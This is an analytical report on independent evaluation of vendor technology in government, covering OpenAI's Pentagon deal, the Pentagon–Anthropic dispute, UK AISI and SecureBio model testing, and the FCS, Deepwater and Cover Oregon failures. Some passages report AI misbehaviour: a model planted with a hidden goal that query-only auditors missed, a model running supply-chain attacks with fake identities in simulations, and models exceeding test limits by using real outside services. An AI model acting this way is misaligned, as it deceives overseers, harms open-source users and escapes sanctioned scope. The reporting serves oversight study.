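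The contract cites a Pentagon directive requiring AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments before deployment. OpenAI does not say who would run those tests. A tool that summarises reports would probably fall outside both this clause and the statute on weapons tests.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not explained who supervises its engineers day to day. The company employs them, but a military official may set their tasks. If a colonel asks an engineer to loosen a filter that keeps blocking lawful requests, it matters whether the engineer needs approval from OpenAI, from the Pentagon's testers or from no one.

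It also hasn't named anyone who tests how well the models perform in classified work. The Pentagon may have assigned a capable team to do so, but outsiders don't know whether that team chooses its own data, or whether OpenAI's engineers attend the tests and help score them.

The route for reporting a failure is also unknown. An engineer who discovers the missing bomb warnings might tell the office that runs the project, a manager at OpenAI or an independent tester, but OpenAI has published no rule that requires a report or protects the person who makes one. Gabriele Chiulli's job, by contrast, included assessing the security of the Army command software that Chiulli warned about. The safety researchers' duties are just as vague, since "in the loop" could mean reading logs every day or taking a call after something goes wrong.

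Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because the details of a classified system could help an enemy. But naming the office that tests the models and publishing the rules for reporting faults to it would presumably help an enemy very little. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's engineers have influenced the Pentagon's evaluations, though there is no evidence of such influence so far.

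### The Pentagon's fear of its vendor

While OpenAI was promising to keep control of its safety software, the Pentagon was treating a similar power at Anthropic as a threat. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic had accepted most military uses of its model, Claude, but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused.

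Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which he said raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

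The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, stated the fear in more general terms. It argued that a vendor who can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage, and that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how to fight a war. This concern applies more to AI than to most weapons because the vendor keeps changing the product after the sale.

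### Two rulings on one decision

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on all but one of its claims. Lin found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes the designation.

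On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. It applied a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

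The Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand as interpretations of different laws. Their findings on why the Pentagon acted are harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation, while the majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the Washington judges the government could decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November,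 Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The ruling is also relevant to OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, so it can also change what the Pentagon's system will do. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's limits in writing, which gives the company some protection, but Anthropic's terms had also contained limits before Hegseth demanded their removal. An engineer who reports a forbidden use may therefore put OpenAI's government business at risk, which makes engineers a less dependable check on the Pentagon than OpenAI suggests.

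Anthropic based its refusal partly on a judgment about its own product. In the order that first blocked one designation in March, posted online as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin summarised the company's view that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic may well know Claude's weaknesses best, but the Pentagon had reason not to let a vendor alone decide whether it was ready. Independent tests could have shown how often Claude failed at such tasks, but not whether the Pentagon ought to attempt them.

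Testing each new version before use would also reduce the risk that a vendor quietly changes a model, though it would not stop the vendor from withdrawing the service. Some changes would still be hard to catch. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank FAI, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not. Pentagon testers who can only query a cloud service could still count missing bomb warnings, but they would struggle to rule out a hidden instruction.

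FAI also doesn't trust the government to be the only evaluator. The American bodies that can test advanced models are part of the executive branch, which has great power over AI companies and might want models to favour it. FAI proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within GAO.

### How Britain's institute tests OpenAI's models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the government's science and technology department, has shown how an evaluator can use a developer's help without handing over control of the test. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

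AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wrote the accompanying report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the test network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November with the cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

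AISI needed OpenAI to run this test, because the public can't use the model with its safeguards off. But AISI built the network, and so decided what counted as success. Under the IEEE standard, that gives it strong technical independence, and its management is separate from OpenAI's because it is part of a British government department.

The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. This agreement is weak evidence of independence, since a compliant evaluator would also have agreed. A September finding that was less welcome to OpenAI is more persuasive evidence. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model attacked open-source software projects in 29.2% of AISI's simulations, creating fake identities and submitting malicious code.

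AISI has also been open about its own mistakes. A setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold. In July, models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the limits of a different AISI test and used real outside services. AISI detected this itself, stopped the tests and told OpenAI. It also publicly acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" made the behaviour possible, CyberScoop reports. Errors like these can occur without a vendor influencing the testers.

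OpenAI still controls outside evaluators' access. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review has a good security reason, but a company that can refuse such requests has some influence over what an evaluator can discover. Time also limits what evaluators can discover. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the model's release on 17 November, and AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

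A second outside evaluator, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a fault in the same model early enough for OpenAI to fix it, and then confirmed that the fix had worked. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, including to a variant with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version with its external filters off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. It reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version. When SecureBio repeated the test, the new version refused every request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

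Neither group tested what the Pentagon uses. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, whereas OpenAI says it will not give the Pentagon models without guardrails. Success is also easier to judge for a break-in than for a summary, which can be fluent and still omit the bomb. Evaluators of the headquarters' tool would need security clearances, the original reports and the exact version the staff use, with its safety stack on. OpenAI's embedded engineers could provide that version and help explain its failures, as long as the evaluators chose the reports, hid them from the engineers until the test ended and scored the summaries themselves.

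## Contractors as program managers: Future Combat Systems and Deepwater

In the early 2000s the US Army and the US Coast Guard each hired a contractor to help manage an entire modernisation program. Such a contractor, called a lead systems integrator, may help set requirements, choose and manage suppliers, and test the result, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2010). That is far more formal authority than an AI company's embedded engineer normally has. After both programs ran into trouble, auditors and congressional committees documented who had decided what, in more detail than is public for any of the AI systems.

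### Why the agencies wanted an integrator

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was the Army's plan to replace most of its combat equipment with 14 major weapon systems linked by a new information network. The Army meant to develop them all together in about five and a half years, less time than it typically takes to develop a single weapon. In 2003 it hired Boeing as integrator, and Boeing brought in a second contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC).

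The Army believed it could not manage Future Combat Systems alone, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007). Its infantry, armour, artillery and aviation communities were used to developing weapons separately. It had too few software and network specialists, and too few people to staff a program office for each system. The Pentagon's civilian workforce had shrunk by 38% between 1989 and 2002. The Army also hoped that a contractor it did not have to keep for production would put its best effort into development.

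The Coast Guard gave a similar reason for using a contractor to manage Deepwater, its program to replace or modernise the ships and aircraft it uses far from shore. O'Rourke (2011) writes in *Coast Guard Deepwater Acquisition Programs* that the service thought the work was beyond its small purchasing staff. In June 2002 it chose Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a venture led by Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The Coast Guard set performance requirements and gave the venture some latitude in how to meet them.

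In both programs, the agency hired an integrator because it already lacked the necessary skills. Both agencies would have found these systems hard to judge under any contract, so the integrators are only partly to blame for weak evaluation.

### Boeing and the Army as one team

Boeing's staff heavily outnumbered the Army's on the teams that jointly ran FCS. The network team had 28 integrator representatives for every Army representative. The team for crewed vehicles, an area where the Army had more expertise, had about 15 for every one. These ratios overstate the Army's presence, because GAO found that the Army's count included staff from other contractors.

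The Army wrote the original operational requirements, then refined them with Boeing as the design developed. One requirement limited the crewed vehicles to 24 tons so that a C-130 transport aircraft could carry them. At that weight they could not carry enough armour, partly because a lighter armour the Army was developing had proved less effective than expected. The Army raised the limit to 29 tons and accepted that the vehicles would need a larger aircraft. That may have been the right decision, but it also meant that an evaluator would pass a 28-ton vehicle that would have failed under the original limit.

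The Pentagon objected that GAO had confused the Army's requirements with the design specifications that any contractor derives from them. GAO agreed to describe Boeing's role as "refinement" rather than "definition", but still considered it unusual because the Army would ordinarily have set the requirements for each vehicle itself.

Boeing also jointly led the organisation that tested the prototypes, whose members came from Boeing, SAIC, the Army's program office and the Army's testing command, ATEC. Boeing had a lead role in developmental testing and recommended the number and type of prototypes to build. ATEC therefore depended on Boeing to run enough early tests and fix the faults they revealed before the operational test. Members of the Army's testing community worried that they could not test independently enough while working so closely with the integrator, and GAO questioned whether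 Boeing was too involved in testing its own solution. The statute that keeps contractors out of operational tests does not cover developmental ones.

Boeing also had a product of its own to protect. It was developing two important pieces of FCS software, including one meant to work like an operating system for the whole network. Its first agreement with the Army was an "other transaction", a type of agreement the Pentagon later used with AI companies. It let Boeing and SAIC compete for subcontracts if they took certain precautions. Members of Congress objected to using this type of agreement for such a large program. The ordinary contract that replaced it barred both companies from competing for further FCS subcontracts, though Boeing kept the software work it already had.

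GAO's main concern was that the Army would gradually lose the ability to judge the program independently. Army officials helped choose suppliers as far down as the fourth tier, so they would share responsibility if a supplier failed. The Institute for Defense Analyses had warned in 2004 of a tension between the officials' roles as Boeing's teammates and as its customer. The fee was a poor check on Boeing, which could earn more than 80% of the $2.3 billion total by 2011, before the prototypes had demonstrated their capabilities. At the first milestone under the new contract, Boeing received the full fee for that milestone, about $100 million, partly for updating an analysis of how effective the force would be, although the criteria did not specify what result the analysis had to show.

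The Office of the Secretary of Defense could have provided the independent oversight that was missing, but it never held a decision review planned for 18 months after the start. It also let the Army use the Army's own cost estimate when an independent one was 24% to 43% higher. Boeing's closeness to the Army does not explain these choices. FCS accounted for most of the Army's investment in new equipment, so the Army's leaders had reason to favour it regardless of who was on the teams.

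GAO described risks, but it did not identify any test that Boeing had made easier or any bad result that Boeing had hidden. It thought the Army had been thoughtful about the arrangement and candid about its own limits. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2009, before the main demonstrations, so nobody learned how the joint test organisation would have handled a serious failure.

### The patrol boats and a $42,000 review

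Deepwater's patrol boats failed. According to the government's allegations, as summarised by the court in *United States of America v. Bollinger Shipyards, Inc., et al*, the integrator's proposal for the program included lengthening the Coast Guard's 110-foot boats to 123 feet. The Coast Guard planned to convert 49 of them as a stopgap until a new class of boat was ready. Bollinger Shipyards, which had built the original boats, designed and carried out the conversion as Northrop's subcontractor.

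A Navy unit that specialises in small combat craft had designed a similar extension and thought this one had a high risk of failure. Scott Sampson, who then worked for the unit, described its warnings at an April 2007 hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published as *Compliance with Requirements of the Coast Guard's Deepwater Contract* (2007). In August and September 2002 the unit contacted Debu Ghosh, head of the Coast Guard's boat engineering branch, and the technical director for surface vessels in the Deepwater office. It contacted Bollinger's head of engineering soon afterwards.

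Ghosh shared the concern and asked the unit to price a review. The unit quoted $42,000 for 14 days of support at the shipyard and an analysis of how the longer boat would behave at sea. The Deepwater office would not pay. Ghosh testified that he could not get support because the contract was performance-based, which made the contractor solely responsible for the success of the design. By that reasoning, a government check duplicates work the contractor has already promised to do. But if the design failed, a right to compensation would not give the Coast Guard the boats it needed.

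The first converted boat, the *Matagorda*, returned to the Coast Guard in March 2004. In September its deck and side buckled amidships in seas reported at four to six feet. Coast Guard engineers then found an error in the strength calculation that Bollinger had submitted.

The calculation concerned the section modulus, which measures how well a hull's cross-section resists bending. The stress in the hull equals the bending moment, the turning effect of waves and weight, divided by the section modulus. If a panel buckles at 100 units of stress and the sea produces 120, the panel will fail. But a calculation that mistakenly doubles the section modulus will put the stress at 60, and the boat will appear to have plenty of strength in reserve.

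The government later sued, alleging that Bollinger had given the Coast Guard a figure twice the boats' true strength, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bollinger Shipyards Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Suit*. The government also alleged that the yard had run the calculation three times and submitted only the highest result. It claimed that Bollinger wanted a number high enough to avoid further scrutiny, according to filings reported in WorkBoat's *Feds ask court to reverse Bollinger case dismissal*. A judge dismissed the suit in 2013 because the government had not presented facts suggesting that Bollinger acted knowingly or recklessly. An appeals court revived it, WorkBoat reported. Bollinger settled in 2015 for $8.5 million, with no finding of liability.

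The settlement did not establish whether the yard deceived anyone. That question matters less for evaluation than for blame, because the Coast Guard had relied on the vendor's own number and would have missed an honest mistake just as easily. An outside naval architect who repeated the calculation would probably have caught the error.

The Coast Guard had steel straps welded to the hulls and restricted how crews could use the boats, but the hulls kept deforming and some breached. On 30 November 2006 it withdrew all eight converted boats from service. The conversions had cost about $95 million. It had accepted seven of the boats by July 2005, ten months after the *Matagorda* buckled, and took the eighth later. In May 2006 it extended the integrator's contract by 43 months for performance that O'Rourke describes as good but not excellent. After the first failure, Ghosh was able to award six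 contracts to outside consultants to find the cause.

A loss of financial independence inside the agency explains this failure better than a lack of skill does. The Coast Guard had an engineer who saw the danger, and the Navy had specialists who predicted it two years in advance. But Ghosh had no budget of his own for an independent check, and the office that could have paid for one was responsible for delivering the program. The contract with the integrator made this worse by giving that office a reason to refuse.

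### Who certified the electronics

The integrator also certified some of its own work on the boats' electronics. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *110'/123' Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) examined a complaint about this equipment to DHS, the Coast Guard's parent department. The contract required cables that give off little smoke in a fire, and the integrator certified about 85 cables on each boat that did not qualify. It also certified that 30 outdoor components on the boats met the weather standards, although some did not and others had never been tested.

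The contractor wrote on the certification form for the *Matagorda* that no weather requirements applied and that the certification was "not really beneficial". The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the Coast Guard would have noticed the problem if it had reviewed the form. The Coast Guard said it did not know about the problem until July 2005.

Leo Mackay, who ran the integrator, told the House committee that both sides had at first understood the weather standard to apply to the hull and machinery, and had corrected this together in 2005. The inspector general thought the requirement was clear from the start and that a contractor in doubt should have asked. The complaint was wrong on some points, however. The cable shielding met the contract. The security cameras left gaps in coverage but also met it, because the contract called for a video system without saying how much of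 the boat it had to cover.

The earliest objections came from Michael DeKort, who had worked on the boats' systems at Lockheed. He raised them in joint meetings with the Coast Guard and eventually took them to Lockheed's chief executive. Joe Michel, the Coast Guard's lead engineer for the electronics, testified that he had independently reached many of the same conclusions and had raised them as high as he could within the program. Lockheed rearranged some equipment in response but kept the cables it had bought. Close contact did help here, because it let a government engineer hear a vendor employee disagree with the vendor.

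It did not give either man a say in acceptance. Cathy Martindale, the contracting officer, made that decision, relying on her technical representative's judgment. She accepted the *Matagorda* with a list of known defects for the contractor to fix later, which she described as common practice. The list did not include the weather problem. Martindale was the only contracting officer for four Deepwater projects and told the committee she was "spread very thin".

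### The defence of joint teams

Northrop's James Anton told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the Coast Guard had taken part throughout. Its staff made up about half the attendees at two major design reviews, and it kept an office at the shipyard. An inspection board examined each boat before acceptance. The American Bureau of Shipping, a private body that sets standards for ships, also approved the first conversion without reservations. According to Anton, neither side's engineers had found the root cause of the structural problems.

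His account suggests that the vendor's work was not simply hidden from reviewers, but reviewers can discuss a wrong number without recalculating it. Anton said the bureau had examined the hull extension and the new deckhouse, while the government later claimed that Bollinger had wanted to avoid the bureau's review of the structure. Both accounts could be true if the bureau never checked the strength of the whole lengthened hull. GAO had found that the joint teams, the Coast Guard's main way of overseeing the integrator, struggled to do their job.

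Supporters of integrators argue that private firms understand fast-moving commercial technology better than the government does. FCS offers some support for using them. Working as one team with the integrator let the Army change priorities quickly and veto suppliers that contractors normally choose alone. The Army could also insist on common engines and sensors across its vehicles.

In Government Executive's *Big Contracts, Big Problems* (2007), GAO's head, David Walker, said GAO had worried about Deepwater from the start because the government oversaw it too little. He said the Army's close partnership with Boeing carried a different risk, that officials would become too invested in decisions they had shared with the company. More contact with the contractor might have helped the Coast Guard, which had handed over too much of the evaluation, but it would not have helped the Army, which was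 in danger of evaluating its own choices.

### What the government changed

In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over as integrator. It split Deepwater into separate programs, wrote more detailed specifications and began hiring more of its own experts. Washington Technology's *IG* (2009) reports that the new National Security Cutter, built under an earlier contract, had structural problems even though it met the contract's terms, and that the Coast Guard had to renegotiate part of the deal. The Coast Guard was also seeking money back for the patrol boats.

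The Pentagon announced in June 2009 that it was canceling the FCS contract and told the Army to divide the work into separate programs, which did not use an integrator. FCS had begun with immature technologies, and its estimated cost had roughly doubled by 2006, so its cancellation is weak evidence about the integrator's effect on testing.

Congress restricted the use of contractors as integrators. A fiscal 2007 law required limits on them, and the Pentagon's purchasing policy director then said that only companies with no direct financial interest in a program's individual systems could take the role. A fiscal 2008 law led to a January 2010 Pentagon rule that prohibits new integrator contracts, with limited exceptions. A 2009 law required the Pentagon to revise its rules on integrators' conflicts of interest. The Congressional Research Service reports that in October 2010 Congress sent the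 president a bill to bar the Coast Guard from using integrators, with some exceptions.

These laws would not reach most companies that embed AI engineers. They cover major systems, which in 2010 meant more than $155 million of development or $710 million of procurement. They also define an integrator as a company that does little of the building or performs management work close to the government's own functions. Anduril's position in the Army's new command system resembles Boeing's in some ways, but Anduril builds much of the product, so it would probably count as an ordinary lead contractor.

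### How far this applies to AI engineers

An embedded AI engineer can't usually choose suppliers, certify compliance or lead a test organisation. If the agency keeps those powers, it avoids the formal delegation that did so much harm in Deepwater. The FCS teams are a closer parallel, because the contractors' influence there came from daily work on shared decisions and from the number of skilled people on each side. A small agency with one data scientist and five vendor engineers has a better ratio than the Army had on its network team, but the data scientist may have a dozen other projects.

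AI vendors may have a greater knowledge advantage over agencies than the FCS and Deepwater contractors had. When FCS began, much of its technology did not work yet, so Boeing had little experience with the finished product. An AI company's engineer may have seen the same model fail for other customers. A naval architect can recalculate a hull's strength from the drawings, but there is no comparable formula for how often a language model will leave a bomb warning out of a summary.

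On the other hand, an agency can test an AI model much more cheaply than a boat, and without waiting for rough seas. It still needs testing money that the program office can't withhold. Ghosh asked Congress for something similar in 2007, when he said Coast Guard engineers should again have their own funds for independent surveys and design work.

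## Consultants in public IT: Oregon's health insurance exchange

Debu Ghosh, the Coast Guard's boat engineer, could not get $42,000 for an outside review, but Oregon paid a consulting firm, Maximus, to report on the quality of its health insurance exchange project. The exchange was a website where residents were meant to compare plans, find out what public help they qualified for, and enrol. Maximus warned of serious problems for almost two years. Oregon kept its launch date of 1 October 2013 until the weekend before, and the public never got to enrol online as planned.

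The fullest account of the failure is the *Cover Oregon Website Implementation Assessment* (2014), which the governor's office commissioned from First Data, another outside firm. First Data interviewed 67 people and collected more than 3,200 documents. Oracle, the main supplier, let it interview only one employee, an executive who had joined the project a month after the failed launch. Much of what First Data reports about Oracle's work therefore comes from Oracle's customers and from Maximus.

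### The state as its own integrator

Oregon wanted a single system to handle private insurance, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food aid and cash assistance. It picked Oracle's software in May 2011, after the only other company it had invited to demonstrate a product dropped out. Oracle had said that the software met 230 of the state's 237 requirements without customising. Two years later, a project assessment estimated that 40% of the system was custom configuration. The state had evaluated the product in detail itself before buying it, but evidently did not learn how much work remained.

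Oregon originally planned to hire a separate systems integrator to configure the software and make the parts work together. Carolyn Lawson, who became chief information officer at the Oregon Health Authority in July 2011, dropped that plan. She told First Data that integrators did not want to bid because the requirements were unclear and the state had received only $48 million of the $96 million it had requested. Other officials said the state wanted to save money, rely less on vendors and prepare its own staff to run the system. Maximus reported another reason, which was that choosing an integrator could take nine of the project's 27 months. In November 2011, Maximus warned that the state would now have to act as prime contractor and take on more of the risk.

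The state then hired Oracle to supply the missing skill. The health authority issued 43 purchase orders to Oracle, worth about $132 million, most of them for consulting paid by the hour. Oracle's staff were to "assist" and "support" the state, which would direct their work. Some orders included the sentence "completion of deliverables is not a condition precedent to payment of fees". If Oracle estimated a task at 1,000 hours and took 1,500, it earned 50% more. The state also gave up the buyer's usual way of enforcing acceptance, which is to withhold payment until the product passes.

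These terms made Oracle's consultants resemble embedded engineers, but Oracle, the health authority's technical and business teams, and Cover Oregon (the public corporation created to run the exchange) all worked at separate sites in Salem and Portland. Oracle's staff ran system integration tests, which check whether the parts of a system work together, and Maximus thought these testers did not fully understand what the system was supposed to do.

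### What Maximus saw

Maximus sent the health authority quarterly reports rating the project in 19 categories, and Cover Oregon monthly reports covering 23. It attended meetings, interviewed staff and analysed the project's data as the work went on. KATU's *Audit reports chronicle Cover Oregon’s failure* (2014), an investigation by a Portland television station, concluded that Maximus's first report predicted nearly all the major problems.

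In November 2011 Maximus warned that Oracle had bought many of the products in its package from other companies, and that nobody knew how well they fitted together. The core system later took longer than expected to set up. In February 2013 Maximus told executives to consider cutting features, adding technical staff or extending the schedule. By September it was reporting that each new Oracle release increased the total number of defects, and it recommended that Cover Oregon stop paying Oracle's invoices until state lawyers had reviewed the contract.

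Oracle's own progress figures were an even clearer warning. On 1 May 2013, its dashboard showed that the developers had completed 5,696 of an estimated 7,408 hours of work, or 77%. By 21 August they had completed 7,911 hours, more than the May estimate, but the estimate had grown to about 8,983. The remaining work had fallen from 1,712 hours to 1,072 in 16 weeks, or by 40 hours a week. At that rate the developers needed another 27 weeks, but the launch was six weeks away.

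Few people at Cover Oregon could have done this sum, because project staff had what they described as an "almost zero" view of the dashboards. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2014) alleges that Oracle tightly controlled access to the software during development, so officials had to rely on Oracle's demonstrations and reports. Still, an architect at Cover Oregon was able to examine part of the code in May 2013 and criticised its quality. Rocky King, Cover Oregon's director, said he first learned of problems with the development from this review, although Maximus had been reporting such problems for a year.

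### Who received the warnings

Officials outside the project shared Maximus's doubts. In a mid-2012 email that Oracle later published, Bob Cummings, the legislature's principal IT analyst, told Maximus that the team "might luck out and get something useful up", but that he was not optimistic (Cummings, 2012). Ying Kwong, who oversaw IT investments for the state's administrative department, told Cummings that the project was a "beast" whose anatomy was unknown, so nobody knew how to shoot it. The Oregonian, which obtained Kwong's message, found that senior officials ignored repeated warnings from Maximus, Cummings and Kwong.

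The warnings reached the people in charge unevenly:

| Who | What they heard | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The legislature's fiscal analysts | Regular Maximus reports | They repeated the warnings but could only make recommendations |
| The legislative oversight committee | King's monthly assurances, and no Maximus reports | Members said they had never heard of Maximus's role |
| Cover Oregon's board | Some Maximus reports, but mainly King's updates | It kept voting until October 2013 that King was complying with its launch policy |
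| The governor's office | A legislator's letter about one Maximus report, then assurances | It learned on 30 September that the site would not open the next day |
| The federal agency overseeing exchanges | Status reports, several without Maximus's ratings | It let Oregon proceed after a review in mid-September |

In September 2012, Dennis Richardson, a legislator who helped lead the budget committee, wrote to Governor John Kitzhaber that Maximus was warning of the state's next "multi-million dollar I.T. project fiasco". Maximus had marked 11 of its 19 categories red, according to The Lund Report's *Nathanson Bill Requires Quality Assurance for IT Projects That Cover Oregon Ignored*. Richardson recalled the governor replying that they needed to trust the team. The governor's office then heard that the team had dealt with the problems.

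The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had more power than most of these bodies because it paid for much of the work. In June 2013 it told Oregon that its contingency plans lacked detail, but it accepted the launch plan three months later. CMS's oversight was also weak in other states. GAO's *State Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2015) reported that states had spent about $1.45 billion of federal grants on IT for their exchanges. It also found that CMS had not always clearly defined, documented or communicated who was responsible for overseeing the projects, according to ThinkAdvisor (2015).

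### Why the warnings did not stop the launch

Leaders who did read Maximus's reports had grown used to them. Maximus rated the project's overall health and governance mostly red from June 2012 to September 2013. People told First Data that this seemed normal for such a large project on such a tight schedule. They had a point, because a director cannot tell from a rating that stays red for 16 months whether August is worse than May. The project's own managers rated the same work mostly yellow, sometimes in the same document.

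Cover Oregon's leaders said that Oracle's staff were more encouraging, regularly telling them that the next release would work. "The Oracle leadership told me they'd be ready, and I trusted them," King said, adding that he had let the dream affect his judgment. At the board's meeting in August 2013, an Oracle manager promised the technical resources needed for a successful launch. King passed this optimism on to legislators, telling them on 16 September that Cover Oregon was "on track to launch", though by then the plan was for a staged opening.

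Maximus had no power to overrule him. First Data found that none of the project's overseers could compel it to follow their recommendations or even note their concerns. Responsibility was also split between the health authority, the human services department and Cover Oregon, with no single person in charge. The state's central purchasing office had lost its power over the health authority's contracts in June 2011, when the legislature created Cover Oregon.

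Late testing also helped people stay hopeful about the launch. Cover Oregon had planned to start user acceptance tests, in which the buyer checks that the system does what its users need, in April 2013. Development ran late, so the tests began in June. Nearly half of them found defects. Many tests had still not been run going into the final weeks, and testing was incomplete on the launch date.

On 28 September Cover Oregon tried to run the system from beginning to end, with Oracle's leaders present. The test failed, and King said he was "pulling the plug". He had disregarded a year of written warnings about risk but acted at once when the test visibly failed. If Cover Oregon had tried the same test in July, even with a few simple applications, it would have had time to prepare another way to enrol people. Its contingency plans mostly covered outages of a day or two, and residents had to fill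 in forms that staff processed by hand.

In January 2014, more than three months after the launch date, federal specialists visited the project and found that Oracle still had not given the state comprehensive test results. Their report suggested that Oracle might be "throwing bodies rather than skillset at a problem", according to the Associated Press (2014). On 25 April the board voted unanimously to move to HealthCare.gov, the federal website.

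Maximus reached its findings independently. It used its own methods and kept criticising the project even though the project's managers read its reports, and nothing in the record suggests that Oracle's staff persuaded it to soften its criticism. Their reassurances did affect King, who had to decide whether to believe Maximus or Oracle. An agency can therefore receive an honest evaluation and still launch a system because it trusts the vendor's assurances.

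First Data proposed a state office with the power to stop troubled projects. A bill then before the legislature would have required outside reviewers for IT projects worth more than $5 million and obliged senior officials to act on the problems the reviewers reported. Either change would have addressed the lack of authority, but the power to stop a project also needs a clear test for when to use it. Maximus had rated parts of the project red from the start, so a rule that halted work at any red rating would have stopped it almost immediately. The state could instead have committed to switch to the federal website unless 100 sample families could enrol by 1 August. That rule would have been easier to apply and harder to explain away.

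### Who was to blame

Oregon sued Oracle in August 2014, accusing it of "racketeering activity" that had cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Fortune (2016), Oracle countersued in 2015, claiming that officials connected with Kitzhaber, who had left office by then, had caused the failure and shifted the blame. The state argued that Oracle had misrepresented its product and had in practice acted as the integrator. Oracle replied that the state had taken that role itself and expressly excluded it from Oracle's contracts.

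First Data's finding that Oracle was not the integrator supports Oracle on this point. Oracle also complained that requirements kept changing and that test cases arrived as late as mid-October 2013. A separate firm was redesigning the screens until March 2013, and one person on the project estimated that its last delivery affected up to 80% of them. No contractor could have tested those screens thoroughly in time. A fixed-price contract might not have helped much, because the supplier would probably have charged extra for every change.

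The evidence is less favourable to Oracle on the quality of its work and on what it told its customer. Oracle says it warned the state for months that the technology would not be ready, whereas King says Oracle's leaders promised that it would be. Both could be true if Oracle's engineers raised problems with the project teams while its executives reassured the director. First Data heard that Oracle had threatened to stop work unless a new contract was in place when the project passed to Cover Oregon in 2013. Cover Oregon wanted terms that made Oracle more accountable, but financial problems had brought the handover forward and left little time to negotiate them.

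Oregon and Oracle settled in September 2016. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon & Oracle Reach Settlement Worth More Than $100 Million* (2016) presented the settlement as a large recovery for the state, but most of its value was in software and support. The cash came to $35 million, according to the Associated Press's *Oregon settles lawsuit for botched health care rollout*. Of that, $25 million covered the state's legal costs and $10 million went to science and technology education (Darrow, *Oracle and Oregon Settle Nasty Lawsuit for $100 Million*, 2016). Oregon had spent about $300 million on Cover Oregon and had asked for $5.5 billion, according to Willamette Week's *Oracle Will Give Oregon $100 Million in Cash and Software to Settle* (2016).

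Oregon had just fought Oracle over a failed system, and it settled for a deal that included six years of free Oracle software. That may have been the best offer available, but it also gave the state a reason to build more of its systems on Oracle's products. The settlement dismissed all the cases permanently, so no court decided who had caused the failure.

### Do outside staff erode a buyer's own skill?

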